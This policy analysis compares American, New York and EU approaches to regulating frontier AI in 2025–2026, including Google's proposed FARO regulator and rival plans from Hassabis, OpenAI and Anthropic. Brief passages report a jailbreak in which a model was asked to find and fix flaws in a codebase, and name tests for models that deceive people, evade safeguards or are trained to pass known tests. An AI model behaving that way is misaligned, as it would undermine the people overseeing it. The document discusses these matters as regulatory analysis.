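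Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline, lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

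New York's bill documents, unlike California's, don't list supporters and opponents, so they don't show whether Google or Microsoft took a position. CCIA opposed the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the amended law in December but kept asking for a federal standard.

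After New York copied most of California's approach, the two laws were a weak example of the conflicting state rules that companies complained about. A developer could write one framework for both states and report every serious incident within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency. Companies could still object that another state might pass conflicting rules.

### Google's requests to Washington

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, its programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Google sent a 12-page reply on 13 March, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). Google wrote that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the costs of bad regulation.

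Google repeated its 2023 position that governments should rely on existing regulators for AI applications and intervene only where necessary. In 2023 it had also warned against rules on the underlying technology, but it now wanted a "unified national framework for frontier AI models" focused on national security. It asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that "affect" these models.

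The word "affect" could cover many state laws. For example, a law against biased hiring software affects a frontier model if an employer uses the model to sort applications, even though the law does not regulate how Google trains Gemini. Google's own summary of the submission refers more narrowly to state rules on "frontier AI development". The wider wording would help Google and Microsoft more, because they also build AI into products for employers, hospitals and banks.

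Google proposed few federal duties to replace the state laws. It preferred technical standards to legal definitions and thresholds, arguing that standards can keep up with the technology. It also wanted the government to work with industry and allied countries on protocols for finding national security risks in frontier models. The submission didn't propose requiring developers to test models before release. If the administration had adopted the plan as written, states would have lost their power over frontier models before Congress had decided what, if anything, to require of companies.

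Google opposed making developers liable for how customers use their models, arguing that developers often can't see or control that use, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). This is truer of a model that customers download than of Gemini running in Google's own data centres, where Google can at least look for signs of abuse.

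Google wanted copyright exceptions that let developers train models on publicly available works without long negotiations with the owners. It also asked for privacy law to treat publicly available information differently from other personal data. Google had an obvious interest in both because it had spent 25 years indexing the web.

Other requests concerned Google's cloud business. Google complained that the Biden administration's export rules for AI chips placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". According to EMEA Tribune, Microsoft had said in January that it was confident it could comply with the rules. Google also suggested that officials consider policies to make suppliers' systems work together and to combat "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices", and it warned that "legacy technologies" posed risks to government systems. Google named no company,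 but six months earlier it had complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's software licences.

Preemption was a common request among the responses that Just Security reviewed. OpenAI, for example, wanted relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic asked for stronger federal testing of models for national security risks and tighter export controls on chips, but not for preemption. Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the largest American AI companies did not all want the same things. Their views on export controls differed roughly by business model, since Google sells cloud computing abroad and Anthropic has no data centres to fill.

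Microsoft also gave its views, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Two associations, TechNet (2025) and BSA (2025), did so in their own names. BSA's first recommendation was that federal agencies adopt more AI, which would also have increased its members' sales.

### Smith's testimony in May 2025

Two months later, on 8 May, Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee with Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The hearing was about the race with China, and the witnesses asked for little regulation and a lot of government support, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025).

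In written testimony in *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, more money for basic research, and training for half a million new electricians over the next decade. These requests concerned Microsoft's largest costs, as the company was spending more than $80 billion that financial year on AI infrastructure and building it in more than forty countries. The testimony does not mention preemption, liability, model testing or licences.

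He kept one part of his 2023 plan, the idea that a licensed data centre might have to show compliance with export controls. He now supported "qualitative standards" for secure data centres that would prevent chips from reaching China, but he objected to the Biden rules' limits on the number of chips customers in countries such as Switzerland, India and Israel could receive. Microsoft had therefore moved closer to Google's view of the export rules since January, but it still accepted some security duties for cloud hosts.

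Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked the witnesses how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be. He cited SB 1047 as a warning, saying it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a kind of California motor vehicle department for registering models. In fact, both houses had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and the final text required neither registration nor approval.

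Altman said prior approval would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and warned against "these pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", according to the hearing record (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 request for a federal agency that would license models before companies deployed them. The word "including" suggests that he had federal approval in mind too, though he may have objected mainly to approval by individual states.

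The political setting had changed more than Microsoft's position. Republicans now controlled Congress and the White House, and Cruz used his questions to invite the witnesses to reject regulation. OpenAI had moved in the same direction. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Smith's position on licences was close to Altman's in both years, so Smith's testimony is also weak evidence of how a diversified company behaves independently of its partner.

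Smith did ask for some rules. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, Smith said yes, while Altman said only that it could be helpful. Smith later argued that the United States couldn't influence other countries' laws if it had none of its own, saying, "You must do something." He suggested starting from Cruz's idea of a light approach and building support for it abroad. He also repeated his 2023 request that countries recognise one another's rules.

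Senator Cynthia Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed with Altman that fifty different sets of state rules would be "quite bad", and nobody did. Smith's silence suggests he had no strong objection to preemption, but he didn't ask for it.

On copyright, he wanted a balance that let people earn a living from creative work and gave AI developers access to data. He said Microsoft supported letting newspapers negotiate collectively, a concession Google didn't make in its submission.

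| Issue | Google, March 2025 | Microsoft (Smith), May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Override state laws that affect frontier models | No request; against approval requirements by states |
| Liability | Developers shouldn't answer for customers' misuse | Not discussed in the written testimony |
| Copyright | Exceptions for training on public material | A balance; newspapers may negotiate together |
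| Testing | Standards and security protocols, written with industry | Standards that industry writes and NIST adopts |
| Prior approval | Not requested | Warned against it |

### The fight over state laws

Two weeks after the hearing, on 22 May, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal rules on frontier models to replace them. To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, so a state that wanted the money would have had to suspend its AI laws.

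The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. The companies argued for it less openly than Amodei argued against it. He wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Microsoft's public record was mixed. Its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said at a scientific meeting that the idea of no regulation would "hold us back", The Guardian reported.

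On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on matters such as child safety had collapsed the night before, and even Cruz voted for removal once his side had lost. Many senators who voted for removal still wanted a national rule.

The administration pursued the same aim through its own powers. Its AI Action Plan, published later that month, proposed limiting some federal funds for states with "burdensome" AI laws, according to National Law Review. President Trump said at the launch that there had to be "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry". Republicans then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

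In late November Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, told Fox News that more than 1,000 AI bills were going through state legislatures and asked how American companies could compete with China under so many different rules. The figure fairly reflected the amount of legislative activity but overstated the burden on frontier developers, because most state AI bills never pass and many deal with matters such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI.

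Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or states' own purchases of AI.

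Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the executive order did not stop SB 53 from taking effect as planned in January 2026. The order still gave companies a reason to wait before accepting new state rules and states a reason to keep their laws modest.

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. It proposed that states should not regulate the development of AI or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. It advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules and preferred to rely on existing agencies. It thought training on copyrighted works was lawful but that the courts should settle the question. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their control over where companies build data centres.

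On all these points except data centres, the framework was close to what Google had requested a year earlier. Other companies and investors had asked for similar things, which Trump's officials already favoured, so the resemblance doesn't show that Google persuaded the administration. The framework was nearly the opposite of Smith's 2023 plan, which depended on a new agency. It would also have given developers fewer duties than SB 53, unless Congress added some. By the end of May, Congress had not passed a law based on the framework.

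### The EU code of practice

The European Union's rules took effect while the US federal government was debating whether to regulate AI. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026.

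The Act states these duties in general terms. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

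The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter requires signatories to fill in a standard form about each model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. The copyright chapter requires them to respect websites' instructions not to collect their content for training. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. For those models, signatories must write a safety framework, test for specified dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and send the Commission a report on each model. They must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators.

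The EU code requires considerably more than SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, while SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it injures someone.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

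Microsoft raised few objections, and Smith told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign once it had read the documents. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, three days before the duties began and after OpenAI and Anthropic had made the same decision. Walker wrote that the final code was better than earlier drafts but that the Act and the code could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slowed approvals, and requirements that exposed trade secrets.

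The second worry is odd, because neither the Act nor the code requires official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Walker may have meant that companies required to report on each model could end up waiting for the Commission's reaction. The worry about trade secrets is easier to understand, since the Commission can ask for details of how a company trained its model. But the Commission must keep them confidential, and the code doesn't require companies to publish them.

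The copyright chapter contains a provision written for companies like Google and Microsoft. It encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that websites don't suffer in search results for refusing to let AI developers use their content. The provision doesn't apply to Anthropic, which has no search engine. Publishers had long complained that they couldn't keep their articles out of Google's AI products without losing readers from search.

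### Did a large European business make signing more attractive?

There are good reasons to think so. The Act's maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so reducing the risk of a fine was worth far more to Alphabet than to Anthropic. Alphabet earned 29% of its 2024 revenue, about $100 billion, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google has also built Gemini into its search engine, so it couldn't take its models out of Europe without making its main product worse there. And it already had to deal with the Commission on competition and online content, which made a public refusal more damaging.

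Microsoft's business customers gave it another reason to support the code. A European bank that builds a service on a Microsoft product needs information about the underlying model for its own compliance, and its lawyers would find the code's standard form useful. Microsoft would also benefit from OpenAI signing, because Microsoft depends on OpenAI's documentation.

Meta is a counterexample. It is diversified in the sense that nearly all its revenue comes from advertising rather than from selling AI models, and it earned about $38 billion in Europe in 2024. It faced the same formula for fines but refused to sign. Meta's practice of releasing model weights may explain some of the difference, because a developer can't easily monitor a model that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed even though they had much smaller European businesses to protect.

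A company therefore did not need a large European business to sign the code, and having one did not guarantee that it would. Google's European business probably made its decision easier, since its stated objections were serious enough to have justified a refusal if it had had less to lose. The code was also less of a burden on the signatories than its length suggests, because the large developers already had safety frameworks and the Act would have applied to them whether or not they signed. The companies that accepted outside evaluators in Europe belonged to associations that opposed a bill requiring none in California, where the companies lost nothing by staying out of the argument.

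## June and July 2026: Google proposes a regulator, Microsoft asks for clear rules

In March 2026 the Trump administration advised Congress not to create a new body to write AI rules. In June it intervened in the release of frontier models three times in less than four weeks. It invited developers to let the government examine models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Google published its proposal for a regulator on 25 June, and two weeks later Smith complained that the government was regulating AI without telling companies the rules.

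### Three interventions in June

Officials were mainly worried about cyberattacks. Earlier in the year Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A model that can find such flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

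*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it first. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design this process, and it expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

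Because the test is classified, a company can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

In a letter on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The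 law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed a way to check their users' nationality.

The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This is Anthropic's account, based on what officials told it and on a report it believed had led to the order.

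Anthropic complied, but objected that the same standard would stop almost all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

The next case was less confrontational. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, the first such American request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

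OpenAI announced that it was limiting the preview at the government's request, as part of continuing cooperation. Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's models off the market, and it must have known what a refusal could lead to. Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026). OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, and Fable 5 had returned by then.

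Neither case involved a Google or Microsoft model, but both companies had reason to worry. Both resell Claude, and Microsoft builds most of its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. A government letter to Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore remove something that Google or Microsoft was selling, even if neither company received a letter itself.

### How Google's regulator would work

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a 21-page white paper, appeared on the day the press reported the request to OpenAI. Its first half proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that developers would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments as supervisors. FARO could pay market salaries to attract experts, and its staff could hold security clearances. The board would consist of independent directors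 and industry representatives, but Google did not specify the proportions.

Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google accepted the 10^26 threshold as a first test, although it called a count of operations alone a poor measure of risk. FARO or NIST would promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Smith had also proposed, in 2023, starting with a computing threshold and later moving to a capability test.

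Members would have these duties:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would set levels of risk and a response to each, and would cover the security of model weights, plans for serious incidents and internal oversight.
2. Notify the government of any model that advances the state of the art in a sensitive national security field, and give it early access, as the June order envisaged.
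3. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, attest to FARO that they had followed their framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
4. Undergo a procedural audit by an independent auditor every year.
5. Later, once FARO had approved technical standards, submit models to substantive audits.

Most of the early duties resemble those in California's SB 53, plus the yearly audit that California's legislators had removed. The substantive audits would go much further, but Google gave no date for them, and FARO would first have to decide what counts as a safe model.

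Google also wanted three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and test results. A company could respond to the findings and present a plan to address them before the auditor finished the report. The final report would go confidentially to FARO.

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, attests that it has done so, and releases a model in March. In November an auditor finds that the company tested an early version of the model but not the one it released. The report goes to FARO with the company's plan to do better. Customers who have used the model for eight months may never hear about the mistake. FARO would at least know, whereas SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. But the auditor would catch the mistake only if the predefined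 documents recorded which version the company had tested.

Google had reasons for these protections. A report explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and companies are more likely to be candid if their mistakes don't immediately make the news. But the secrecy could be narrower. For example, FARO could publish whether each company passed and keep the technical findings confidential.

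The paper is vague about enforcement. Google described the bodies it wanted to copy as writing and enforcing binding rules, and it wanted FARO to check developers' practices before they launched a model in the United States. It did not say what FARO could do to a company that made a false attestation, and it mentioned neither fines nor a power to stop a release. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, introduced the audits as "independent, voluntary". Perhaps Google meant them to be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Until FARO could impose penalties, its rules would not be binding in the way a law with fines is.

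The paper proposes no duties for cloud hosts, such as the customer checks in SB 1047. Its position on state laws is milder than that of Google's 2025 submission, which asked the administration to support preemption. Google wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, and that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, which it didn't name. Google is not on California's September 2025 list of SB 53's supporters, though it may have meant another state or given its support privately.

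In 2023 Google had opposed a "Department of AI" and warned against rules on the underlying technology. FARO would be a specialised central body with rules on that technology. It would be outside the government, which matters because Google had feared a slow federal agency, but Google's earlier objection that upstream rules can't fit every use of a model also applies to FARO. Google justified the change by citing recent advances in models' cybersecurity and biology capabilities.

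### The comparison with FINRA

Google's best-known precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. Google also cites stock exchanges, the body that sets reliability rules for the power grid, and the American Medical Association. The last is an odd choice, since doctors can practise without joining it and state boards issue their licences.

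| | FINRA | FARO, as Google proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 firms | Developers of frontier models, probably about a dozen at most |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Independent and industry members, in no stated ratio |
| Federal supervisor | SEC, which must approve most rules | An agency that Congress or the president would choose |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not specified |
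| Disclosure | Publishes disciplinary actions | Audit reports go to FARO in confidence |

The most important difference from FINRA could be membership. If ten developers shared a hypothetical budget of $200 million equally, each would supply a tenth of it, and the staff would know which companies paid them. FINRA does not depend as heavily on any single broker. The problem would be smaller if the supervising agency set and collected a fixed levy, because a company could not pay less in response to a decision it disliked.

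In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examined plans for a regulator modeled on FINRA. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. They compared industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. They also warned that a public majority on a board may not be enough, since public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

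The comparison with credit rating agencies fits the auditors in Google's proposal better than it fits FARO itself. Bond issuers could choose among competing agencies, so the agencies had reason to be lenient. A developer would have only one FARO, but under the paper it could hire its own auditor. An auditor would have much less to gain from leniency if FARO assigned the auditors or limited a company to a few years with the same one.

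The Council's paper also raised a problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every company's best models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. It would also need guaranteed access to the models, because companies now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Google's early plan doesn't solve the access problem, since FARO would receive an attestation and auditors would receive documents, but neither would necessarily test the model.

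In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objected that the regulated companies would fund FARO, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. He did not think this made failure certain, but he was alarmed that Google wanted the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator sometimes has to delay a product because the evidence is incomplete. If it is also required to protect speed under its founding documents, a company can present its release schedule as a national interest.

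There is still a good case for such a body. The people who know how to test frontier models work mostly for the companies that make them, and a government laboratory on civil service pay would struggle to hire them. Even OpenAI, which preferred a government evaluator, asked Congress to give that evaluator special hiring rules and competitive salaries. A single body could also apply the same tests to every developer, which no company can do alone. The Council's paper accepted that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer and opposed delaying it. Its remedy was to divide the work, so that only money from outside the industry paid for writing the safety standards, while AI companies paid for shared testing equipment.

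The events of June also help the case for a standing body, because they showed that direct government control had its own failings. Anthropic lost two products on a Friday evening because of a Commerce Department letter that gave no details of the danger. A standing body with published tests would have given the company something to appeal to and officials a better-informed view of whether the jailbreak was dangerous. But Google wanted FARO to complement the national security agencies' early-access programmes, and nothing in its plan would stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

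### Chatbots and other everyday products

In the second half of the paper, Google argued that what it calls "widely-deployed AI" needs no new federal regulatory regime, because existing laws on fraud, employment, privacy and copyright already apply and Congress can amend them where they fall short. This is the "spoke" part of Google's 2023 plan, to which Google added FARO for the dangers that belong to no sector.

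The boundary between the halves is less clear than the layout suggests. Google described everyday applications as ones that run on less capable models, but it also puts its frontier models into search and office software, and a bank's loan assistant might run on the most capable Gemini available. If the boundary depends on the kind of harm, the division makes sense: FARO would deal with whether that model could help make a weapon, and the banking regulator would deal with whether the assistant lent fairly. If the boundary depends on the model's capability, it would be unclear which half covered the loan assistant.

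On the first reading, which is more likely, the split would benefit Google. The new regulator would examine a few model releases a year for a short list of national security dangers. It would have no say over search rankings, advertising, YouTube recommendations or how Android presents an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic would get the same treatment for their chatbots, but they have far fewer other products to protect from a regulator whose authority might grow.

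Google did ask for a federal law requiring chatbots to remind users that they are not people, and to respond to questions about self-harm by pausing and showing crisis resources. For children, it wanted filters on sexual and romantic content and a ban on game-like rewards that encourage heavy use. It also wanted Congress to require machine-readable watermarks in AI-made images, video and audio. Google would have to obey these rules too, though the watermarks would be a small burden because it already has its own system, SynthID. It proposed that companies use commonly supported standards, so competitors would not necessarily have to adopt SynthID.

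Google's other requests served its existing businesses more directly. It again wanted courts to treat training on public web pages as fair use, with an opt-out for website owners and a takedown process for outputs that copy a work. It asked for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, and compared the task to building the interstate highways. It also offered to pay for the energy its data centres needed, so that households would not have to.

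Gondwe mainly criticises the split itself as a way of using power. By calling cyberattacks exceptional and everything else familiar, Google helps decide which harms lawmakers treat as urgent. He argued that existing laws require a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution, while many harms from AI accumulate through small decisions by several companies. His example of a local newspaper applies particularly well to Google. Search engines and chatbots summarise the paper's reporting, so fewer readers visit its site and its advertising income falls, although nobody has clearly copied an article. He added that an opt-out helps a freelance journalist, who may not know that a developer used her work, much less than it helps a large publisher with lawyers.

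He is right that leaving such cases to existing law is a choice that would often benefit Google. It is less clear that a specialised AI regulator would help the newspaper. Testing a model for dangerous biological capabilities requires different experts and evidence from deciding what a search engine owes a publisher, and stronger copyright or competition law might help it more. The second half of the paper needs separate scrutiny because Congress could adopt its requests on the strength of the first half, which many people support.

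### The plans of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It would give a regulator more power than Google's paper would. Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source developers.

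At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them with federal agencies and the national laboratories, looking for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to evade its safeguards. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and downloadable models but exempt models below the frontier.

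Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, because a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without making it any safer. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough. Google's paper, published three weeks before his essay, has no such provision. The later essay wasn't a revision of company policy, since Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a personal manifesto. But the Council on Foreign Relations called the essay's terms "Google's proposal", and lawmakers may remember them that way.

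The two model-only developers had published their plans in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. This would become mandatory once CAISI had enough staff and money. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted annual outside audits and federal preemption of state laws on the same risks.

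Eight days later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

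| | Google's paper | Hassabis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests a model | The developer; outside auditors later | The standards body, with federal agencies | CAISI | A government agency or authorised private evaluators |
| Who can block a release | Not specified | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | Nobody but the developer | The government |
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations, then a capability test | Those above regularly updated benchmark scores | The "most capable" | Above 10^25 operations, from companies with large AI revenue or research spending |
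| State laws | Federal government should lead | Not discussed | Preempt those on frontier safety | Preempt only with an equally strong federal law |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the three executives as converging on independent tests, American leadership and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, summarised the plans similarly. The executives do agree on outside testing, a change for an industry that had mostly reported on itself, but they disagree on who can stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework give nearly opposite answers to that question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called the two answers sharply different, and added that most of the institutions OpenAI's plan needs do not exist yet.

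Altman was also promoting an international version. He had suggested a forum on standards to leaders at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In a Financial Times article on 1 July, he proposed that the United States lead the forum, which would make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios compared the proposal to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier models, so the forum would have some power over governments, but that is different from the power to stop OpenAI releasing a model in the United States.

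The plans would have handled the Fable case differently. Under Google's early scheme, Anthropic would have attested that it had followed its framework, and an auditor might have reviewed the matter months later. Hassabis's body would have tested the model before release and worked with Anthropic on the jailbreak afterward. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have made recommendations and Anthropic would have decided what to do. Anthropic's own plan would still have let the government withdraw Fable, but only after an outside assessment and under rules against arbitrary decisions.

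Anthropic also wanted civil fines tied to global annual revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations. Like the EU's fines, these would cost Alphabet far more than Anthropic for the same breach, although Anthropic may simply have wanted fines that large companies would notice. Google's paper mentions no fines, so Alphabet would avoid that cost under its proposal.

Hassabis's plan drew unusual praise from competitors. Altman and Musk welcomed it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent", according to Axios. Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that the venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block also supported it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

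Critics again worried that the agreement would favor established companies. Axios observed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a certification process, while start-ups and open source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this concern, but like the threshold in Smith's 2023 plan, it wouldn't help a young company that was catching up with the leaders. FARO would be harsher on such a company than SB 53, because Google proposed no minimum revenue for members. Anthropic's framework covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

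### Smith on rules and supply

On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 was due to reach the public, Fortune published an interview with Smith about Washington's AI policy. "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," he said (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He added that companies could not plan without rules, but that everyone was reluctant to call for regulation.

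The June order supports his complaint. Its threshold was classified, its process was unfinished, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went through the procedure it described. Nolan noted that the government had not disclosed how it chose trusted partners or which models it would examine next. A company planning a September product launch could not have known whether to expect a 30-day review, a phone call from the White House or no government contact at all.

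Smith thought officials were right to act against Fable in response to what they took to be an urgent cybersecurity risk, and that frontier models needed assessment before release. He objected that export control was the only regulatory tool they had. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and turned to export law when it refused. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions only the order, not an earlier request. According to Nolan, legal experts also doubted that export controls, which Congress did not design for a service that customers reach over the internet, would have survived a court challenge.

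His position had changed again since May 2025, when he warned senators against requirements for prior approval. Now he wanted the government to have a light touch but enough power to "do what needs to be done". Assessment before release is compatible with his 2025 warning if a company can release its model whatever the result. But he also defended the government's decision to withdraw a model from the market, which is a strong use of its power. He did not propose an institution, a threshold or a penalty, so his comments are much harder to compare with SB 1047 or FARO than his 2023 plan.

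Smith was more specific about foreign customers. The order against Anthropic alarmed politicians in Europe and Canada. One French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and a British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost important technology overnight. Smith thought they had misread the order, because the government wanted Fable off the market everywhere and had used the export rules to do that. But he accepted that Washington and American companies now had to show that foreign customers could rely on them. He told Nolan that people would not buy Microsoft's services without "certainty of supply, continuity of supply".

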